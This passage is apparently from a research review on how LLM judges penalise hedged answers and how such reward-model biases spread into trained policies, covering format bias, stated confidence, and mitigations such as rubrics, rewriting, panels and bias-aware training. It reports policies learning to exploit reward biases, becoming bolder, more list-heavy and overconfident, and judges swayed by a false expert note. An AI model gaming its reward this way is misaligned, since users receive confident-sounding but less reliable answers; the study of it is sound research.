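The trait becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. A higher average reward does not guarantee this, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers far more weight than the rest. A reward model could give hedged answers lower scores on average but give a few of them exceptionally high scores, and at a low coefficient those few could make hedging more common.

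The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always words its answers the same way. Training can only change how often the model produces the kinds of answer it already gives, so it cannot reduce hedging in a model that never hedges.

### Format bias in trained policies

To find out whether a reward model's bias reaches the policy, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model with both 0.7% biased bold pairs and 1.4% biased list pairs. They used it to train a Llama 3 8B model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and tried three methods:

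- In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers at once, and the policy learns from the reward model's rankings of them.
- In iterative DPO, this happens in three rounds, with the latest policy writing new answers for each round.
- In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward model scores the policy's new answers throughout training.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
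|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Both methods that used fresh answers ended up producing more bold text and lists than offline DPO. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because after one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy, which had trained on 60,000.

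The formula above suggests why fresh answers matter. Fewer than one in 250 of the starting model's answers had bold text, so the reward model had few such answers to favour. The first round of training made bold text more common, which gave the next round more to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues also reset the reference model in each round, so the penalty applied only to drift since the previous round. Under the exact solution, three rounds with a factor of 58 each would multiply the odds of bold text by about 190,000.

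In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, PPO probably stopped well before reaching that kind of limit. It multiplied the odds of bold text by about 79, using an initial penalty coefficient of 0.01. At that coefficient, the best policy would show the same increase with a bonus of only 0.044, equivalent to a judge that picks bold text 51% of the time. The reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of test pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't report by how much, but the bonus was probably larger than 0.044.

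The added labels caused only part of the increase. When the team trained a different version of Llama 3 with offline DPO, bold text and lists became more common even under the reward model with no biased pairs added, although the biased reward models further increased the formats they favored. Two members of the team had earlier helped train a policy from the same starting model on larger, unaltered preference datasets, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary preference data can evidently make these formats more common, as deliberately biased labels do.

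A reward model can pass on its bias even when the policy is not trained. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Choosing from 256 answers instead of taking the first raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that formatting spreads because it is easier for a model to change than the quality of its content. Deleting "I'm not sure" is about as easy as adding bold text, so the argument should hold for tone, but they did not measure certainty. (They did count answers with an "affirmative" pattern, which means opening with a word like "Sure".)

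### Changing the reward to change stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to assertiveness, the confidence that a model states as a number from 0 to 10. They examined policies and reward models, then altered the reward to see whether the policy's stated confidence would change.

The first experiment compared public versions of two policy models, Llama 3 8B before and after PPO and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. On six sets of questions, the earlier versions' stated confidence varied more, while the later versions gave mostly high scores.

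To test whether reward models might be the cause, they took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a public test set, and ended each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 9". High scores were drawn at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. When two versions of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for the worse answers. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the models scored the worse one higher much more often than before.

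The reward models' preference was weaker, but still present, without the prompt that told them what the numbers meant. Every test compared a high number with a low one, and none compared either with no number, so the results can't show whether the models rewarded confidence or penalised doubt.

These findings suggest that the reward models' bias made the policies more confident but do not prove it, since the training changed much else about the policies. For a better test, the researchers ran PPO themselves with two kinds of altered reward. PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes an existing one and fine-tunes it on four versions of each labelled pair, with the preferred answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ each given a high confidence score $h$ and a low one $l$. The loss for each pair is

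$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c,h) - r(y_c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_r,l) - r(y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term trains the reward model to score preferred answers higher when they express high confidence, and the second trains it to score rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. The loss never compares the two answers, so it relies on the reward model already telling them apart.

PPO-C keeps the original reward model but changes how its score is used. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

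$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the policy outputs a confidence of 9 out of 10, and 1.4 if it outputs 2 out of 10. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 and 0.6 at those confidence levels. High confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer scores above the average.

For comparison, the team ran ordinary PPO, in which no training prompt asked for a confidence score. They also ran a version that kept the original reward model but used PPO-M's prompts, some of which asked for a score. This second version differs from PPO-M only in its reward model.

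Leng and colleagues report accuracy and expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. For a model that is overconfident in every group, adding this error to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence. (If some groups are underconfident, the true average is lower.) Applied to Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning, this gives:

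| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | Original reward model, prompts ask for confidence | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Science exams | 97% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Common sense | 93% | 94% | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| Common misconceptions | 87% | 89% | 99% | 87% | 79% |
| Counting objects | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Professional knowledge | 91% | 91% | 100% | 89% | 81% |

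Ordinary PPO raised stated confidence by less than two points. When the training prompts asked for a confidence score, training with the original reward model raised confidence almost to the top of the scale on every set of questions, including school mathematics, where the policy was right only 10% of the time. A bias in the reward has little effect on a behaviour that the policy rarely shows during training, which is consistent with the $p(1-p)$ term in the formula.

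PPO-M, which replaced only the reward model, lowered confidence on all six sets, by 2 to 12 points. With Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, confidence also fell on all six, by 7 to 10 points. The prompts, the starting model and the algorithm were the same, so the reward model must have caused the change, apart from any random variation between training runs. This is the best evidence that a policy's expressed confidence depends on the reward.

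The policies became less confident overall, but their confidence scores were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the six sets, Llama's AUC was 0.55 before PPO and 0.51 after training with the original reward model on prompts that asked for confidence. With the altered rewards, it was 0.56 for PPO-M and 0.54 for PPO-C, close to its value before PPO.

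Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than it was before training, but their results for Llama in the setting above don't support this. Calibration error fell on four of the six sets because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

Neither method reduced general ability much. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Combining the two methods worked no better than using one.

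Both methods treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as correct. If a judge preferred a wrong answer because it sounded sure, PPO-M will train the reward model to reward high confidence on that answer. The methods can remove the link between a confidence score and the reward, but they cannot correct the labels.

### Evidence from policies trained on AI labels

A comparison in Leng and colleagues' appendix comes close to a direct test. It includes a public Llama 3 8B model before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. By the same calculation as above, the model's average stated confidence rose by 1 to 5 points on all six sets of questions. Accuracy also rose on all six, so some of the added confidence may be justified. The comparison had no matching model trained on different labels, and it measured confidence as a number the model stated, without examining how the answers were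 worded.

Zephyr, another model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, became more certain about which token comes next. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that its average token entropy, which is lower when a model strongly favours one next token, fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. Low entropy does not imply assertive wording, however, because a model can assign high probability to the words "I'm not sure".

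AI labels can change a model's style. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, the project that discarded inconsistent verdicts, a judge labelled pairs of answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. DPO then trained the model directly on those labels. After training on only 89 pairs, the model's rating for sounding like natural speech rose from 2.06 to 3.67, and a measure of repetition, the fault the judges had cited most often, fell from 0.114 to zero. On prompts held back from training, the new answers won 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. The paper does not report whether the answers also became more assertive.

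The studies that did examine wording involved human preferences. Zhou and colleagues found more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty after RLHF, and Hosking and colleagues found Llama 2 unusually assertive for its quality. Neither comparison isolated the effect of the labels.

Even if a policy did become more assertive after training on AI labels, the judge might not be the cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows errors made with high confidence through the training stages of Tülu 3, a family of open models. They rose from 63 to 258 during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference labels were involved. They increased again with DPO, and again with verifiable rewards, which need no judge. (The answers averaged about three tokens, too short for a hedge, so this too is a finding about the model's probabilities and not its wording.)

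Hedges can also disappear without preference labels. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, substantially reduced the use of expressions such as "perhaps" and "I'm not sure" in the model's written reasoning. A drop in hedges after RLAIF would therefore not be enough to show that the judge's preference caused it.

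The claim that a biased AI judge makes a policy more assertive is thus an inference from separate findings. Judges mark down hedged answers, reward models can learn a surface feature from few labels, and training shifts policies toward what the reward model favors. The least certain step is that reward models learn the penalty on hedging from ordinary AI labels, where hedged and unhedged answers also differ in quality. To test the whole claim, researchers could have one judge label the same pairs twice, once as written and once with the hedges removed. They would then train one policy on each set of labels, both with the original answers, and compare how often each policy hedges when it is right and when it is wrong.

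## What can be controlled while the labels are being made?

Developers can try to keep tone out of a preference label before a reward model learns from it. Researchers found that judges still penalized hedged answers under each of four controls: a warning about tone, written criteria, reasoning before the verdict and a reference answer. The evidence for the other controls (separate checks for some kinds of question, neutral rewriting, filtering and panels of judges) concerns other biases or general accuracy.

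### Instructions and written criteria

The simplest control is to warn the judge. In an appendix to *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, the EMBER researchers added one sentence to the judging prompt: "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." In a separate test, they had the judge reason before its verdict. They tried both prompts on one judge, Llama-3-70B. The table shows how often it was right:

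| Test | Ordinary prompt | With the warning | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer, plain | 94.8% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Single correct answer, hedged | 91.8% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Pair, both plain | 88.5% | 88.3% | 94.8% |
| Pair, right answer hedged | 72.0% | 74.1% | 87.1% |
| Pair, wrong answer hedged | 95.5% | 94.6% | 97.1% |

The researchers conclude that both prompts make the judge more robust, but this holds only for the pairs. The warning reduced the loss caused by hedging the right answer from 16.5 points to 14.2 on pairs, but increased it from 3.0 to 4.3 on single correct answers. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

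The wording of the warning may be part of the problem. It describes the markers as deceptive without explaining what to do about them, which a judge could take as a reason to distrust the whole answer. An instruction to treat "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" as the answer "Nouakchott" would be clearer, but the researchers did not test one.

Written criteria should help because the judge has to score qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately, which leaves less room for an overall impression. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models grade answers to job interview questions on a five-point rubric. The hedged answers were good answers that GPT-4o had reworded to add phrases such as "I think" and "it seems", and the researchers checked that the content was the same. The hedged answers still scored about 20%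 lower on average than the confident ones (2.610 against 3.276).

Every prompt in this experiment included the rubric, so the result doesn't show whether the rubric reduced the penalty, but the penalty was still large. Some of it may be fair, because the hedges included "sort of" and "kind of", which make a technical explanation vaguer. Kharchenko and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the bias. It fell a lot in some models but stayed the same or grew in others.

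A rubric can also address tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends criteria that reward appropriate hedging as a partial remedy for judges' preference for a confident tone. But to decide whether a hedge is appropriate, the judge must estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. If it can't, it can only reward the presence of a hedge, and a policy could then raise its score by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. The same paper warns that systems can learn to match a rubric's keywords without improving their answers.

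Criteria can introduce their own biases. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores shift when the rubric lists its levels in a different order or labels them differently. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks when some criteria are irrelevant.

A judge can also become stricter without becoming fairer. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), a GPT judge gave lower scores when it used a detailed step-by-step rubric. The researchers suggest that the rubric weakened the influence of length, authority and emotional tone. But lower scores alone don't show this, because a judge that took one point off every answer would also give lower scores, and the gap between its scores for confident and hedged answers would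 stay the same.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that works out the solution first has something to compare the answers with, so it should depend less on tone. On EMBER's pairs, hedging the right answer lowered the judge's accuracy by 16.5 points without reasoning and by 7.7 points with it. But much of this improvement came from the judge getting better at the task, as its accuracy on plain pairs also rose.

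Odds separate the two effects better than percentages do. Without reasoning, hedging the right answer cut the odds of a correct choice from 7.7 to 2.6, a factor of 3.0. With reasoning, it cut them from 18.2 to 6.8, a factor of 2.7. Hedging the wrong answer raised those odds by a factor of 2.8 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. If we take the geometric mean of the two factors in each condition and apply it to two equally good answers, the hedged one would win about 26% of the time without reasoning and 31% with it. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that reasoning removes only a small part of the bias in close comparisons.

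When the judge graded single answers with a reference answer, reasoning made the bias worse. The loss on hedged correct answers grew from 3.0 points to 13.6. Over all 1,000 of GPT-4's answers, right and wrong, the judge's accuracy on hedged versions fell from 89.4% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on plain ones rose slightly. The researchers offer no explanation. Perhaps a judge that writes out its reasoning is more likely to mistake a hedge for a refusal to answer.

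Judges' explanations are a poor guide to what influenced their verdicts, so reading their reasoning may not show a developer when tone has had an effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached a label to each text, such as "written by a human expert in the field" or "written recently (in 2025)", and then swapped the labels within each pair.

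GPT-4o chose the first answer to a question 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Replacing an "unknown source" label with an "expert" label made a difference of 18 points. The explanations from both models gave clarity, fluency or completeness as reasons for the choices, and none mentioned a label.

Marioriyad and colleagues tested labels rather than tone, and their prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. Their experiment shows that explanations can omit what influenced a verdict, but it does not test reasoning that comes before the verdict. In the tool-use experiment by Brown and colleagues, when the judges reasoned first, some reached the right conclusion but still sided with the false expert note.

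The interview study found a similar pattern with hedging. The judges gave a lack of detail as a reason in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the content was the same. Llama 70B described 7 of 11 confident candidates as having at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. A developer who read these reasons would conclude that the hedged candidates knew less. To detect the effect of tone, the developer has to change the tone and compare the verdicts.

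*Judging the Judges* tested reasoning and rubrics on a wider range of models. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 7.3 percentage points, and adding a rubric and judging the answers in both orders brought the total gain to 11.5 points. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and not statistically significant. The study covered biases related to formatting, length, position and self-preference (favouring answers from one's own model family). Since human raters also tend to mark down hedged answers, a judge could agree with them more often without becoming fairer to those answers.

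Bai and colleagues found that reasoning also pushes the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so soft labels lose most of their information.

### Reference answers and other checks

Giving a judge the correct answer does not always stop tone from affecting its judgment. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends including a reference answer that would earn full marks, because this improved the judges' scoring. But in EMBER, GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on hedged correct answers even with a reference answer in the prompt. The judge still has to decide whether a hedged statement counts as giving the correct answer.

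A possible solution is to extract the answer and then compare it with the reference. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this at Tencent in *HRLAIF*. Their judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was poor at labelling pairs of answers to problems with a definite solution. It agreed with human evaluators on 55.6% of mathematics pairs and 48.1% of multiple-choice pairs, which is close to chance, and it tended to favour detailed and stylish answers.

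For these two categories, the researchers replaced the ordinary comparison with a check of each final answer against a standard solution. The preference label then depends on the result:

- If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one wins.
- If both are right, the judge compares the reasoning in them.
- If both are wrong, the pair gets no label and has no effect on the reward model.

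Agreement with the human evaluators rose to 80.0% on mathematics and 82.2% on multiple choice. The judge still labeled all other categories as usual.

Li and colleagues then trained one policy on the ordinary labels and one on the improved set, and had human evaluators assess the answers to 240 new prompts. The evaluators recorded whether each answer was satisfactory, and separately whether they preferred it to the starting model's answer:

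| Policy | Satisfactory answers | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | — |
| Ordinary AI labels | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| HRLAIF | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Training on ordinary AI labels made the answers more popular but less often satisfactory. The researchers found that the popular answers were mostly longer, more detailed versions of answers that were already good enough, while the added detail introduced errors elsewhere. They did not measure assertiveness, but a judge with a preference for style could cause this kind of harm.

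The gap between the two trained policies is 16 of the 240 prompts, and the better final-answer checks may not explain all of it, because HRLAIF also included about 1,000 extra examples for safety training. Satisfaction with mathematics answers was 25% for all three models, so more accurate labels did not visibly improve the policy's mathematics.

Checking final answers should prevent some of the distortion from tone. When only one answer is right, it gets the preference label however confidently the other is worded, provided that the final answers are extracted correctly. Leaving out pairs in which both answers are wrong should also help, since the judge has little except style to separate them, but it removes the chance to teach the policy that a hedged mistake is better than a confident one. When both answers are right, the judge still chooses between them, and tone can still affect the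 label.

Most requests for advice or essays have no standard solution. Li and colleagues suggest unit tests for code, and a search engine could supply evidence for factual claims in other responses. Nobody seems to have tested whether search changes how judges react to tone. It may not help, because the false note still misled judges in the experiment by Brown and colleagues even though they had access to the facts.

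### Rewriting both answers in the same register

If both answers have the same tone, the judge cannot prefer one for sounding surer. A second language model could therefore rewrite both answers in a neutral tone before the judge compares them. The resulting label would apply to the original answers.

The closest test of this, in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), concerns self-preference. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in a shared style, either "attractive" or "humorous". With the attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. A shared style reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the researchers think the content of the answers may account for some of the rest. They did not test a neutral style or measure the effect on hedging.

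Changing only the tone is difficult. In an invented example, someone asks whether the 9.40 ferry runs on Sundays. It usually does, but the captain sometimes cancels it in high winds.

| Version | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| As written | The 9.40 ferry definitely runs on Sundays. | I'm not sure, but I think the 9.40 ferry usually runs on Sundays, though it may not sail in high winds. |
| All markers removed | The 9.40 ferry runs on Sundays. | The 9.40 ferry runs on Sundays. It does not sail in high winds. |
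| Only the writer's own certainty or doubt removed | The 9.40 ferry runs on Sundays. | The 9.40 ferry usually runs on Sundays, though it may not sail in high winds. |

B is the better answer as written, because a passenger who reads it will check the weather. A judge biased against hedging may still choose A. Removing every marker gives both answers the same tone but makes B partly false, since the ferry does sail on some windy days. A well-informed judge might then mark B down for an error that the rewriting introduced.

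The third version avoids this problem by keeping the hedges that describe the ferry ("usually" and "may not") and removing the one that describes the writer's knowledge ("I'm not sure, but I think"). The judge can now detect that B contains a useful warning that A lacks.

Even this version can remove useful information. If B's writer really was guessing, "I'm not sure" was an honest signal that the reader should check the timetable. The judge never sees that phrase, so it doesn't affect the label. Rewriting can therefore stop the judge from penalising honest doubt, but it cannot teach a policy when to express doubt.

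Existing rewriting prompts treat hedges differently. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) describes prompts that remove signs of human or AI authorship from peer reviews. They forbid all "modal hedges", so "the result may not generalise" would have to become a flat claim. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how language models decide consumer complaints, instead requires rewrites to preserve every claim, "including its strength and certainty". This protects the information in the complaint, but in preference labelling it would also preserve the wording that the judge is biased against.

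The complaints study also measures lost information in a way that would suit preference labels. The researchers take versions of the same complaint with stronger and weaker facts and record how far apart the decisions are. They then rewrite both versions in the standard style and measure the gap again. Retention is the second gap divided by the first. A retention of 1 means that the decisions depend on the facts as much as before, and 0.5 means that the gap has halved. A developer could do the same with pairs in which one answer contains a known error.

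*Style over Substance?* (2026), which examines bias in AI peer review, includes the same rules for preserving content in all of its rewriting prompts and then checks the results. Without such checks, a rewriter that neutralizes wording to avoid bias in the judge may introduce its own errors.

### Dropping pairs whose verdict changes

A developer can also use rewriting to test each label. The judge compares a pair of answers as written and again after a change of tone, and the developer keeps the pair only if the same answer wins both times.

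EMBER's results give an idea of how much data the filter would remove. When EMBER hedged the right answer in each pair, GPT-4o changed 5.6% of its verdicts, GPT-3.5 Turbo 19.7% and Llama-3-8B 30.8%. Nearly all the changes were from right to wrong, so if these hedged pairs had been training data, the filter would have removed mostly wrong labels.

Researchers have tried such filters with answer order, but apparently not with tone. One strategy in *Judging the Judges* records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the answers. This strategy raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the gain may come from recording more ties, since a tie counts as agreement when the human label is also a tie.

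A filter based on verdicts does not remove pairs where tone shifts the judge's probability without changing the winner, so soft labels still include that effect. The filter also discards close comparisons most often, and the reward model may learn the most about small differences in quality from those pairs.

Averaging would avoid both problems, just as it corrects for order. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 75% when A is confident and B is hedged, and 45% when their tones are swapped. A filter would drop the pair, but averaging gives 60%, a slight preference for A's content. Averaging requires accurate rewrites of both answers and, if the developer also reverses the order, four queries per pair. Nobody seems to have tested this method on preference labels.

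### Panels of judges

A panel of several judges should cancel out errors that its members make independently. Language models often make the same errors, though, which limits the gain. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, uses this formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The SynthAVE panel had 21 judge configurations and an average correlation of 0.36, so it was worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.36, or about 2.8 votes.

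Other panels have done little better. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They also tended to be wrong in the same direction, and about half of these shared mistakes came from reporting a contradiction too readily. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten judges at 3.5 votes.

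Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, taking a majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on a difficult set of pairs from 46.3% to 48.2%. The correlation between the errors in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model was at least 0.94. (Voting would not help a judge that is wrong more than half the time even if its errors were independent, but the MiniMax models, which were much more accurate, also had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71.)

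Using different models as judges helps somewhat. In the SynthAVE panel, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the panel outperformed each of its members. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

None of these studies measured reactions to tone, but the penalty on hedging looks like a shared error. In EMBER's paired comparisons, all five judges chose an answer less often when it was hedged, so a panel of those five would probably do the same. A majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If nine judges each chose the hedged answer 40% of the time when two answers were equally good, and their choices were otherwise independent, the hedged answer would win a majority only 27% of the time. Averaging the judges'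 probabilities would avoid this amplification but would not remove the bias. Because judges differ so much in their sensitivity to tone, choosing a relatively insensitive one may work better than assembling a panel.

Comparing a sample of the labels with human judgements can reveal some biases that LLM judges share. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, recommend this after finding that Llama 2 favoured whichever option was labelled "(B)". When they used N and P instead of A and B, its accuracy on negative film reviews rose from 15% to 96%, but its accuracy on positive ones fell from 100% to 75%. They warn that this comparison cannot reveal biases that people also have. People probably penalise hedging too, except when they have the right answer in front of them, as in EMBER's human comparison, so a human check for this bias should give raters the solution.

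## Can the bias be removed after the labels are made?

Training on extra answer pairs can greatly weaken a model's response to features such as jargon and vagueness, usually with a small loss of accuracy. It is uncertain how well this works for assertive wording. JudgeBiasBench reports only average results for models trained to resist twelve biases, including assertiveness. Most other methods target length or the overall gap between AI and human labels, so applying them to tone is an extrapolation.

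### Adding counterfactual pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested and then retrained four public reward models. It covers length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, but not assertiveness.

To measure the effect of a feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any traces left by rewriting would be in both texts. Tests of tone could take the same precaution.

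On these pairs, extra length had a correlation of −0.09 with people's choices and 0.67 with the reward models' choices. The link between length and preference was about as weak in the reward models' training data as in people's choices. Correcting the training labels would not have been enough, because the models had learned a strong preference from a weak pattern.

The researchers corrected the models with new training pairs. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and paired this altered version with the preferred answer. Training on such a pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a hard label lowers the altered answer's score relative to the preferred answer's.

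Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to reduce the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

The researchers also trained the models on all three features at once. The models then chose the longer version of an answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rate fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% for people. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%.

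The models already favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so the method had no excess preference to remove. Training against these features slightly increased the models' disagreement with people, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. A developer should therefore measure a model's response to tone before training against it.

### Vague answers and hedged answers

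Before the correction, the reward models chose the vaguer version of an answer about 61% of the time. This can be consistent with the evidence that judges penalise hedging, because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt. The paper's example of a vague answer begins "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition", which sounds quite confident.

The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because these are harder to prove wrong. Admitting doubt doesn't protect an answer in this way, because the reader sees the doubt at once. A judge could therefore mark down "I'm not sure" and still reward an answer that says nothing definite. A policy trained on that judge's labels might stop both expressing doubt and making specific claims.

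The evidence on vagueness is weaker than the evidence on the other features. It comes from 100 questions about language-processing research, and three of the researchers supplied the human judgements themselves. In the example they give, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific one is prose. The models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may come from a preference for lists.

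The two versions in a counterfactual pair for tone should be equally specific. If the hedged versions are also vaguer, a reward model trained to accept hedging will learn to accept vagueness too.

### Bias-aware training

Zhou and colleagues, who created JudgeBiasBench, trained both reward models and judges that write out their verdicts. For most biases, GPT-4o wrote a new rejected answer that contained a subtle error and strongly displayed the biasing feature, while the preferred answer stayed the same. For assertiveness, the new answer was therefore confident but wrong. GPT-4o then checked whether the preferred answer was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the examples. Two people examined 14 of the remaining assertiveness examples and found that 12 had the intended tone and that the preferred answer was still better in 13.

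The reward models learned from the preferred answer $y_c$, the original rejected answer $y_r$ and the new one $\tilde y_r$ together. With one new answer per pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(y_c)/T}}{e^{r(y_c)/T} + e^{r(y_r)/T} + e^{r(\tilde y_r)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant, set to 0.5. Without the last term, and with $T$ equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss for a hard label.

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer at 1.0, the ordinary rejected answer at 0.2 and the confident wrong one at 0.9. The loss is 0.70, compared with 0.18 without the confident answer. Training lowers each rejected answer's score in proportion to its term in the denominator, so it pushes the confident answer's score down about four times as strongly as the ordinary one's.

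The judges were fine-tuned briefly on GPT-4o's reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the judge wrote four verdicts with reasons. A correct verdict scored 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.5 if the reply was badly formatted. Training made verdicts that scored above the average of the four more likely. A developer with existing labels would have to relabel the pairs with the improved judge.

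The table gives results over all the biases that apply to each type of model:

| Model | Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy before the cues | Accuracy after the cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | None added | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Same method, no biased examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
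| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples, not the new loss. Adding the biased examples to the Qwen reward model's ordinary training cut its sensitivity rate from 33.3% to 14.4%. The new loss lowered it only slightly further, to 12.2%.

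The only separate figure for assertiveness is from before training, when the Qwen judge's rate was 23.3%. If that rate fell in the same proportion as the average, it would be about 9% after training. But the judge's rates for individual biases ranged from 12.3% to 42.2% before training, so there is little reason to expect them all to fall by the same proportion.

The loss in general accuracy was small. The judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four public tests of judging than it did after the same training without biased examples. The reward models gained slightly on three of these tests and lost 2.6 and 4.0 points on the fourth, JudgeBench. Increasing the biased examples from a quarter as many as the ordinary pairs to an equal number did not help. The judge's sensitivity rate rose from 10.8% to 11.9%, and its score on one test, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

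### Why the correction can go too far

All three bias-aware models were more accurate with the benchmark's misleading cues than without them. A model that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate either way, so these models had probably learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer, which is a bias in the opposite direction.

The bias sensitivity rate doesn't show this because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. The published averages for the Llama reward model imply that about 7% of all verdicts changed that way, while about 14% changed from wrong to right. Some rewrites may have made the worse answer easier to spot, but models with ordinary training lost about 20 points on the same pairs.

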